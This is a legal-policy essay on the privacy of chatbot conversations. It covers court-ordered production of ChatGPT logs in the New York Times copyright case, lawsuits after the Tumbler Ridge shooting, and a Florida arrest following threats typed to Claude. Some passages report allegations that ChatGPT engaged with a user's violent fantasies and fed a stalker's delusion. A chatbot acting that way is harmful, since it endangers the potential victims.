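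Police obtain many of the chats in criminal cases without a demand to the provider. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that the chats often come from phones that their owners let police search. In September 2025 officers in Springfield, Missouri, questioned a student about 17 damaged cars, and he agreed to a search of his phone. On the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

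## The OpenAI copyright case: retention orders and 20 million chat logs

In a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal court in Manhattan ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, whereas police and prosecutors usually want one suspect's chats. Nearly all of the conversations came from people who had nothing to do with the case. These people could not tell whether the sample included their chats, and they had no chance to claim that any of them were privileged.

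The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI systems. Other news organisations and authors filed similar suits, and the court now handles 16 of them together, as Lee explains. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, while Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes about evidence. One of those disputes is over how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' work, and the best evidence of that is the record of its answers to users.

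### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to the order as quoted by MediaPost. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Under the order, the company kept deleted chats on its servers, although users could no longer see them.

The order took the ability to delete chats away from the people with the least bargaining power, while large organisations kept it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the free version of ChatGPT, the individual subscriptions, the small-business "Team" plan and most developers who build on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data.

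Two users tried to intervene in the case and failed. Wang turned away the first, who had filed on behalf of a company, because a company can appear in federal court only through a lawyer. The second, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order amounted to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang replied in June 2025 that she had told a private company to keep data for a lawsuit, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of surveillance, but it addresses less well the concern of a user who deleted a chat so that nobody could ever demand it, because a stored chat is also open to later subpoenas and warrants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the dispute by calling for an "AI privilege".

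The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September because the plaintiffs wanted it kept. It said it held no conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore have survived after that duty ended.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

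The production orders concerned a different set of chats. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. In July the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, but they later accepted OpenAI's figure. They picked almost 20 million conversations from a list that showed only metadata, such as dates.

The sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. So the deleted chats Wang had ordered OpenAI to save in 2025 were not among the 20 million.

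The two sides then disagreed about what they had agreed. The plaintiffs expected to receive the whole sample. OpenAI said it had only ever offered a sample to search, and in October 2025 it proposed a narrower method:

1. Search the 20 million chats for key terms and for runs of words that match the plaintiffs' works, and hand over the matches.
2. For all the other chats, use automated classifiers to report what people use ChatGPT for, without revealing what anyone wrote.

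In its objection to the production orders, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations would contain their material. In a sample of 20 million, that is between 200 and 1,200 chats.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs on 7 November 2025, and refused to reconsider on 3 December. Her main reason was that chats with no trace of a news article still matter to the case. OpenAI argues that its copying was "fair use", which copyright law allows, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs were entitled to test that argument, which helped make users' unrelated conversations relevant.

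Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI has since complied, according to the company's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, although the judges had treated the earlier reduction to 20 million as a safeguard for users. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the additional logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

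### The sanctions motion

In July 2026 the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that some of the deletions came after the preservation order. They also accuse OpenAI of replacing millions of the chats the plaintiffs had selected with others, and of redacting the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

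OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal response in August, OpenAI said the plaintiffs had based their request for sanctions on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI's list of the year's filings and rulings includes no decision on the motion. In early November, the parties were also waiting for a ruling on fair use, the main question in the case, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

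One of the accusations matters for users' privacy. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no system for searching a large set of conversation logs for specific content. The plaintiffs say that a company witness contradicted this in April 2026, and that OpenAI already had searchable chats with the names removed. If they are right, the parties could have looked for copied articles much earlier, and perhaps exposed less of strangers' conversations. But the plaintiffs might still have insisted on the full sample, because they did not want OpenAI to choose which chats they saw.

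### Wiretaps and volunteers

OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), from the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein. A trial judge had ordered the defendants in an insider-trading case to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The Second Circuit held that he had gone too far because he had not weighed the privacy of the hundreds of innocent people on those calls or limited disclosure to the relevant conversations. It added that a protective order was not enough, because the SEC would still receive the calls.

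*Rajaratnam* looks a lot like the ChatGPT dispute, with thousands of conversations instead of 20 million, but Stein distinguished it on two grounds, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. First, the calls in that case came from secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, whereas nobody disputed that OpenAI had lawfully kept its logs. Second, ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to the company. He agreed with Wang that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were sufficient safeguards. He also held that she did not have to choose the least intrusive method available.

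The point about legality is a good one, because a court has strong reasons not to spread recordings that the government may have had no right to make. The point about voluntariness is weaker. People who typed their problems into ChatGPT chose to share them with OpenAI, not with the Times's lawyers, just as the people on Rajaratnam's calls had chosen to share theirs with whoever was on the line. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie*, the case about location data stored by Google. *Chatrie* limits government searches and doesn't govern civil discovery, but it weakens Stein's argument that users shared their chats voluntarily.

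Stein's ruling is also narrow, because a district judge reviewing this kind of order decides only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Another magistrate judge could accept OpenAI's proposal to search the logs first, and a district judge might well uphold that too.

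OpenAI's objection relied on the ordinary discovery rules and did not cite the Stored Communications Act, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the Act would protect users in a similar case.

### Does removing names protect people?

OpenAI ran the chats through a tool that removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but told the court that this wouldn't make the chats safe to disclose. The tool was not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone directly, such as a medical condition, trading strategy or immigration status.

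Such facts can together identify a person. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) argues that chats are worse for privacy because people explain their situations in full. It reproduces part of a conversation from a Washington Post collection of chats that had become public, in which the Post had blacked out the names. A woman tells ChatGPT that her husband has threatened to kill her, is about to leave for Kuwait and plans to divorce her from abroad, and she asks for help writing a complaint to the authorities.

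Whether that protects her depends on who is reading. A lawyer in New York would read a terrible story without knowing who she was, but her husband, a neighbour or the official who received her complaint would recognise her immediately.

The sample is also less likely than AOL's list to include many entries from the same person, which makes users harder to identify. Reporters identified one woman from AOL's list by combining her searches, which were grouped together. The 20 million conversations come from tens of billions, so at most about one in a thousand is in the sample, and most users probably appear once or not at all. But one long chat can contain as much detail as months of searches, especially when someone pastes in a letter or a court document.

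Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) thought the privacy risk was close to zero in practice. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, could not imagine the plaintiffs' lawyers trying to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, pointed out that the chats were going to experts for analysis, not to the public. This is probably right, but it supports relying on the protective order rather than on removing names from the chats. The order forbids anyone with access from passing the chats on or using them commercially. It works only if everyone obeys it and nobody leaks or loses the data, and Techdirt estimates that at least a hundred lawyers are involved in the litigation.

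Redacting more would not solve the problem either, because a redaction tool can't reliably make a chat about someone's life safe to disclose and still useful to read. To hide the woman with the violent husband from people who know her, OpenAI would have to delete nearly everything she wrote. The plaintiffs already complain that the redactions ruined the sample as evidence.

### What a provider doesn't keep

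Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement avoided the dispute, and the agreement protected them much better than any privilege or privacy argument protected anyone in this case. OpenAI doesn't store these customers' prompts or the answers, so it had nothing of theirs to preserve or hand over.

For everyone else, exposure depends on how long the provider keeps a chat. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept an ordinary chat until the user deleted it, then generally erased it within 30 days. OpenAI could also keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's equivalent, the incognito chat, also stayed on its servers for a while after the chat ended. Anthropic could keep chats for up to five years if the user let it train on them.

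Both companies made exceptions for safety. OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep deleted chats longer for "legal or security reasons" but did not specify how long. If Anthropic's systems flagged a chat as a violation of its rules, the company could keep the chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. It kept the classifiers' results even for businesses with a no-retention agreement.

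A flagged chat could thus last about 24 times as long as a deleted one. There are good reasons to keep flagged chats longer. A company that bans a user needs a record in case the user appeals or comes back under another name. Someone planning an attack may reveal the plan over several weeks, in messages that look harmless one at a time. And if the company reports a user to the police, it will have to show them what the user wrote.

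Misuse monitoring therefore preserves the chats that a prosecutor would most like to read. It will also flag chats from some innocent people. A defendant who asks a chatbot for help explaining an alleged assault to a lawyer has to describe the violence. A classifier may flag that conversation, and the company may then keep it for years even if the user deletes it, whereas it would erase an ordinary deleted chat within a month.

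However, monitoring doesn't justify keeping every chat. Software can scan a message when it arrives, and if it finds nothing wrong, the provider could delete the chat soon afterwards unless the user wants it saved. This would miss some threats that emerge slowly, but keeping chats for 30 days would help catch many of them. Most long-term storage exists because users like to return to old chats and companies want training data. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a plan to encrypt chats so that even the company can't normally read them, while automated systems still look for serious threats.

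Deletion protects chat logs only if it is routine, with short retention periods set before any lawsuit is foreseeable. Once a provider can foresee a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, and destroying it can lead to the kind of sanctions that the news organisations now want.

### Could each user claim a privilege?

Suppose Congress had created a privilege for chats in which people seek legal advice, and some of the 20 million conversations qualified. A privilege normally protects a conversation only if someone objects to its disclosure. The users who would have held this privilege were not parties to the lawsuit, and nobody had told them their conversations were at issue, so they may not have known to object.

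The Times was in a much better position to protect its own chats. It had used OpenAI's models internally, and OpenAI wanted those chats as evidence. Because the Times was a party, its lawyers could argue that a reporter's privilege covered the chats, and Wang denied OpenAI's request. OpenAI complained that she had given the newspaper's chats more protection than those of people with no voice in the case. The court may have had other reasons to treat the two requests differently, such as how useful the chats would be, but being able to object in court clearly helps.

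OpenAI could have emailed the affected users before it removed their names. But if they had objected to even one conversation in a hundred, Wang would have faced 200,000 privilege claims. Many users would also have had to remember what they typed in 2023 and decide whether it met a legal test they had never heard of.

The provider could instead claim the privilege for its users, as lawyers must for their clients, but it has interests of its own. OpenAI may sincerely care about privacy, yet its proposal would also have left the plaintiffs with far less evidence to examine. A court would be wise not to let a defendant decide alone which of its records are privileged.

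A fixed rule would work better, with the court ordering OpenAI to run a classifier over the sample and withhold every chat that appears to seek legal advice. A neutral expert could check some of the results. The classifier would miss some chats, as a filter team would. The plaintiffs would lose little, since a conversation about an eviction is unlikely to contain much of a Times article. OpenAI could still count the withheld chats to show how people use ChatGPT. Providers already use much the same technology to monitor for misuse.

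The court could also let the plaintiffs read the chats but restrict what anyone may do with them. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge can already order that disclosure in a lawsuit does not waive a privilege, in that case or any other. A use restriction could go further and forbid anyone to identify the users or use the chats against them. For most of these 20 million conversations, that would remove the worst danger, that a prosecutor, an employer or a former spouse gets hold of one. Users still would not have the secrecy that a client has with a lawyer, because the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts would read what they wrote.

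## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned but not reported

In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for violent content. Her chats had worried the company's staff, but OpenAI did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Victims and their families are now suing OpenAI for not reporting her.

### The ban and the second account

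OpenAI flagged the account after Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the company's threshold for a report as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning".

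The British Columbia government's complaint, however, alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* puts the number of rejected recommendations at two, though these remain allegations.

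Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, as The Canadian Press reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The weak point in OpenAI's standard was its requirement that harm be imminent. Purcell, the Massachusetts lawyer whose client threatened to burn down a building, knew that the eviction was close. A teenager who writes about shootings in June may be months away from doing anything, if she ever does. A therapist who isn't sure can see the patient again the following week. But OpenAI closed the account, so after June it would not get another chance to decide whether to report Van Rootselaar unless it recognised her when she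 came back.

In a letter to the town in the spring of 2026, quoted by The Canadian Press, Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the banned account. The company promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring potential threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Both are sensible responses to what went wrong. In its lawsuit, British Columbia disputes that OpenAI has delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

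### Did OpenAI owe the victims anything?

Victims and their families filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in California, where the company has its headquarters, and British Columbia filed its own in September 2026. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter.

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. In motions quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), it argued that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI might also use these points to defend itself on the merits, by arguing that other people had better chances to prevent the attack. A Canadian court would not have to follow *Tarasoff*, the California decision on therapists whose patients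 threaten violence.

In another motion, made public on 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It said it was not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". It has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

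American negligence law usually doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, which favors OpenAI. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI was not treating anyone. The case for extending the exception rests on knowledge of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), the logic of *Tarasoff* is that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can at least warn people may have to act.

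The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong argument that OpenAI knew of the danger, because its staff had reviewed the account and discussed calling the police. Their argument that OpenAI could have identified the victims is weaker. Published accounts of the June 2025 chats describe violent scenarios but don't mention a threat against a particular person or school, though the complete logs might. The plaintiffs also have to show that a report in June would have prevented a shooting in February, and police don't always act on a warning; in *Tarasoff*, officers questioned Poddar and let him go.

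The plaintiffs can also make an argument that doesn't depend on a duty to warn. If ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, OpenAI is no longer a bystander, and the case looks more like an ordinary claim about a dangerous product or service. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and urged her to get professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that after a series of cautious answers in autumn 2025, she complained about the newer versions and cut her use by more than 90 percent.

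These totals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because a few harmful answers could matter more than 1,800 refusals. So many refusals to one person are also a warning sign, particularly if many of them came from the second account.

### Lior's proposal for a narrow duty

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposed in April 2026 that courts recognise a limited duty for AI companies, modelled on *Tarasoff*. By Lior's count, 29 US states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 more permit them to, and four have no such rule. Under the proposal, a company would have to take reasonable steps once it had enough warning that a user was dangerous. Depending on the case, it might restrict the account, or alert the police or an emergency contact.

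The duty would be narrow because it would mainly cover conversations that automated systems had already flagged. Lior expects companies to reassure users by making all other conversations inaccessible to staff. On this view, Tumbler Ridge is a relatively straightforward case because classifiers flagged the chats and people reviewed them.

Lior would also consider a duty to users who may harm themselves, and discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit that a father filed in March 2026. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted the account. Such a case has no outside victim to warn, so Lior suggests that adult users might name an emergency contact.

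Lior objects that predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists. Reviewers at a technology company usually have much less training, and they have never met the user. On a service with many users, even a low error rate produces many false reports. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning a shooting. A very good system that finds 90 of them and wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of everyone else would send the police about 50,000 reports about harmless people, along with the 90 correct ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false reports, but OpenAI already had a strict threshold in June 2025, and Van Rootselaar's chats did not meet it.

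Liability would probably push companies towards reporting too much. A family whose relative died after a missed warning has an obvious reason to sue, while a user who had an unpleasant visit from the police may never learn why they came. Police visits can also harm people, especially those in a mental-health crisis. And if users expect to be reported, some of those who most need to talk will stop, as Justice Clark feared therapy patients would.

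Companies might also avoid monitoring conversations, because the duty would apply only if they knew of a danger. Lior answers that courts would reject wilful blindness now that the danger is clear. This is convincing for a company that switches off its monitoring after a court recognises the duty, but less so for one that never had any, unless courts add a duty to monitor. Lior also worries that a duty that broad could turn companies into collectors of sensitive information for the government, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment. The amendment doesn't normally restrict searches by private companies, but it can when the government makes them search.

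Lior argues that a duty to warn is easier to justify for chatbots than for therapists because weak digital privacy leaves less confidentiality to break. If Congress made the conversations privileged, that reason would no longer apply. But Lior's proposal doesn't depend on it, because *Tarasoff* imposed a duty on therapists, who already had to keep their patients' secrets.

A harder question is whether the duty should require an identifiable victim. If courts kept that requirement, the duty might not cover Tumbler Ridge, the case that prompted the proposal. If they dropped it, companies would have to assess every user who writes about killing people in general, including many novelists and angry teenagers. The most defensible version would probably require action only when staff have read the chats and concluded that the user poses a serious danger, whether or not they can name a victim. The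 threshold would still depend on human judgment, but OpenAI would at least have had to justify its decision to someone outside the company.

A legislature could require reports instead of waiting for courts to do so. The nearest existing model is the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report such material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, however old it is. Cheon and colleagues cite research by Grossman and others (2024), which found that these reports had quality problems and that police received more of them than they could handle. Threats would be harder to judge, because a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it but has to guess whether someone will carry out a threat.

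### The order to unseal

The plaintiffs quoted Van Rootselaar's chats in their court papers. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the chats secret, but she mostly refused on 3 December 2026.

Sealing keeps court filings from the public, whereas the protective order in the copyright case helped to justify giving millions of chats to the other side's lawyers. American law presumes that the public may read documents filed in court. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from the same federal trial court in a separate AI case, explains that a party cannot overcome this presumption by pointing to a protective order or making vague claims of harm. For papers closely related to the main issues in a case, the party that wants secrecy must show specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access. For papers on side issues,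 it only has to show "good cause". A brief by Meta (2025) in another lawsuit cites decisions that applied the stricter test to amended complaints, which are among the papers Corley had to consider.

OpenAI gave three reasons for sealing: the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia privacy law and the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which limits what some online services may disclose. Corley found that neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor any government body in the province had asked for secrecy, and that British Columbia opposed it. She called OpenAI's reference to the province's privacy law "vague". No person or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the chats, though the request had been pending for more than a month. She considered a blanket order especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the chats.

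Corley allowed two narrow kinds of redaction, both at the plaintiffs' request: practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. In British Columbia's complaint, the third-party redactions covered a single name. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

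Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file the amended complaints and their briefs publicly on 8 December, including the passages they quote from the shooter's conversations. The complete logs, an exhibit to British Columbia's complaint, remain sealed for now, according to Bot Mutiny, so news headlines about the release of the conversations were slightly overstated. The parties must discuss the logs and file a narrower request within 14 days of the order.

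### If the Stored Communications Act does not apply

Corley's finding on the SCA could affect many more users than the rest of the order. She held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. Because the finding rests on OpenAI's failure to meet its burden of proof in a dispute about sealing, it is not a ruling that the Act doesn't apply, and another company with a better brief could still persuade another judge. But Corley is a federal judge in the district where OpenAI is based, so litigants will quote her.

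If the Act doesn't apply, litigants could subpoena the provider for a user's chatbot conversations, and the user would have to object on grounds such as relevance or work-product protection. Police would need a warrant only if the Fourth Amendment requires one, which is still unsettled. Providers could also give conversations to the police without an emergency, limited only by their own policies and other privacy laws.

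That last consequence is awkward for OpenAI. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could say that its strict threshold in June 2025 followed the law, because the Act's emergency exception concerns dangers that require disclosure "without delay". If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, it did not prevent OpenAI from reporting a serious but not imminent threat, and the company set its threshold for other reasons.

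Her point about consent matters even if a court later decides that the Act applies, because OpenAI, as the recipient of users' messages, might then be free to consent to disclosing them.

### What a privilege would have changed

OpenAI did not claim privilege in any of its three reasons for sealing, and no recognised privilege would have applied. But suppose that before June 2025 Congress had given chatbot users the privilege that therapy patients have.

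A privilege would have made little difference to the ban, because it controls evidence in legal proceedings. OpenAI could still have scanned the chats, had staff read them and closed the account. It could probably also have called the police, as Purcell did. If the new law had also imposed a duty of confidentiality, OpenAI would have needed a danger exception to make that call, and the wording of the exception would have mattered. Cheon and colleagues note that the federal health privacy rules and one of California's disclosure rules both require a threat to be "serious and imminent". Under such an exception, OpenAI could have read the same chats and still decided not to report the account.

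If OpenAI had reported her, the police could have used the chats as a lead, for example by visiting her home and asking about guns. The privilege would have mattered only if prosecutors had charged her with making threats. A court would then have had to choose between *Chase*, which let a psychiatrist warn the police but not testify, and *Auster*, which held that a patient who expected the warning had no privilege.

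After the shooting there was nobody to prosecute, so the privilege would have mattered mainly in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in the case about Vincent Foster's lawyer that a client's privilege survives the client's death. The personal representative of the estate can normally claim or waive it. The representative might want to protect what remains of the family's privacy, or might want the chats published because they shift some of the blame to OpenAI. The representative might also be related to the mother and brother the shooter killed.

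Quite possibly, no representative would have come forward for Van Rootselaar, since no individual in British Columbia asserted even a privacy interest. When no representative comes forward, a lawyer must claim the privilege for the absent client. If the law treated providers like lawyers, OpenAI would have had to claim the dead user's privilege in a lawsuit about its own conduct, and it would have been hard to tell whether the company was protecting the user or itself.

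The crime-fraud exception would probably have exposed chats in which she sought help planning an attack. But under *Purcell*, someone who merely reveals a violent intention keeps the privilege, and someone who describes a violent fantasy has an even stronger claim to it. Chats of those two kinds may be the ones that show what OpenAI knew in June 2025. The plaintiffs could still have asked for the company's internal messages about whether to call the police, since a privilege doesn't cover facts such as who recommended what. OpenAI might then have withheld messages that quoted the chats, or claimed its own attorney-client privilege for any advice from its lawyers.

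The privilege would also have hidden ChatGPT's replies if it covered them, as attorney-client privilege generally covers a lawyer's advice. Corley treated those replies as central to the cases. Without the logs, OpenAI would also struggle to prove the 1,800 refusals, and a court would have to decide what ChatGPT did without reading its replies.

A lawyer can't use a client's privilege to hide malpractice from that client, but this exception covers only disputes between the two of them. The Tumbler Ridge victims had no such relationship with OpenAI. An AI privilege would therefore need its own exception for lawsuits about the provider's conduct, and the provider should not decide when it applies. The exception would be easy to accept here because the user is dead. If Van Rootselaar had survived and were awaiting trial, the same filings would have shown prosecutors everything she had told ChatGPT,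 so the law would also have needed a use restriction to stop them from quoting it against her.

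## The Florida arrest: how a provider scans, reviews and reports a chat

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the police, a step OpenAI had decided against before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The user, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, had allegedly written that she was going to shoot up a sheriff's office, in a message sent only to Claude. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces up to 15 years in prison.

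### The messages and the charge

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, the woman allegedly wrote, "I'm going to shoot up the sheriff's right the [expletive] now." About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was "done" and that she had got a new gun that day. These details come from the arrest report, as relayed by a local news site and Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

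Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that the woman's messages went to a human review team because they were so severe. The team then contacted law enforcement, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The county sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said the woman later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

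Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September under a Florida law on written or electronic threats. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant normally enters a plea, for 2 November. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported a plea, a dismissal or a trial date.

### Is it a threat if only a machine receives it?

Florida's statute makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted by WINK News (2022). So prosecutors have to show that typing to Claude counts as sending something that another person might see. If she had written the same sentences in a paper diary, she would not have sent them to anyone.

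Prosecutors have a good argument from the text. The statute refers to what another person "may" view, and doesn't say that the writer must address that person or that the intended victim must see the threat. Anthropic's staff could read the chat, and some did. Prosecutors could also cite *Heppner*, in which Rakoff treated typing into Claude as disclosure to Anthropic. Disclosure that ends a chat's confidentiality arguably also meets the statute's requirement that another person may view the threat.

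The defence can answer that this argument would also make a violent diary entry in Google Docs a felony, because staff at a cloud company can in principle open a customer's documents. It's also odd to treat the provider's reviewers as the audience the messages otherwise lacked, since they were the only people who saw the messages before the police did, and their job was to look for messages like these.

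The Constitution may help her more than the statute's wording does. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who believes she is writing in a diary may not have thought about other readers. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic publicly reserves the right to share chats with the police, and that "[expletive] you", which ends the second message, sounds addressed to somebody, though she may have been swearing at Claude.

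The statute had critics before anyone used it against a chatbot user. The same sheriff's office had used it to arrest more than 50 children since 2016 when WINK News asked three legal experts about it in 2022. All three called it poorly written and thought it lacked elements that protect constitutional rights.

This problem also comes up outside chatbots. In October 2026 police in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school-issued laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'*). In both cases the police acted on words typed into a system that others could inspect.

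### From diary entry to evidence

Cheon and colleagues use the Florida case to illustrate contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, people share information in contexts that have their own rules, and a transfer violates privacy when it breaks those rules. For example, the rules of medicine allow a doctor to send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

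The theory describes any transfer of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is and the conditions under which it moves. If any of these changes, someone has to justify the transfer again. Cheon and colleagues divide a report to the police into five stages and ask what changes at each.

In the first stage, the woman wrote to Claude, and Anthropic stored the chat so that Claude could reply. Cheon and colleagues take this as the baseline and hold that a company must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this baseline is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. The choice matters a lot to their conclusions, because a company could argue that its terms have always allowed safety scanning, so scanning was part of the original context. They accept scanning to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of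 the scanning.

At the detection stage, software scans the same words for signs of danger and flags any it finds. No person has seen the chat yet. Most users' chats go no further, because nothing in them triggers a flag.

A person then reads the chat, which protects users from a crude filter but also exposes a private conversation to a reader. Reviewers can make mistakes, either by acting on a harmless chat or by failing to act on a dangerous one. In a California lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. She says the company neither warned those people nor cut off his access, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through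 ChatGPT*.

In a referral, the provider sends the chat to the state, which can search homes and arrest people. The provider often discloses more than the message, because the police also need a name or an address. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception is the usual legal basis for these disclosures.

The last stage is use in court, where the purpose changes from preventing harm to punishing someone. In *Purcell*, the case of the lawyer who reported an arson plan, these stages were easy to separate because the police went to the building and found gasoline. They are much harder to separate in the Florida case because, under a threats statute, the words themselves are the alleged crime. When Anthropic warned the police about a danger, it also gave them the main evidence for a prosecution.

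### Eight conditions for a report

Cheon and colleagues then set out eight criteria for a justified report. They derived them mostly by comparing three sets of American rules that let someone break confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception and California's rules for therapists. A "required" criterion has no exceptions. A "presumptive" one allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance. A "recommended" one adds protection, but a report can be justified without it.

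1. The danger is serious harm to life or physical safety (required).
2. The harm is imminent (presumptive).
3. It is clear which person, place or group is at risk (presumptive).
4. A human decides, on facts in the conversation, and the company has published which kinds of fact are decisive (required).
5. Only risks to other people go to the police (recommended).
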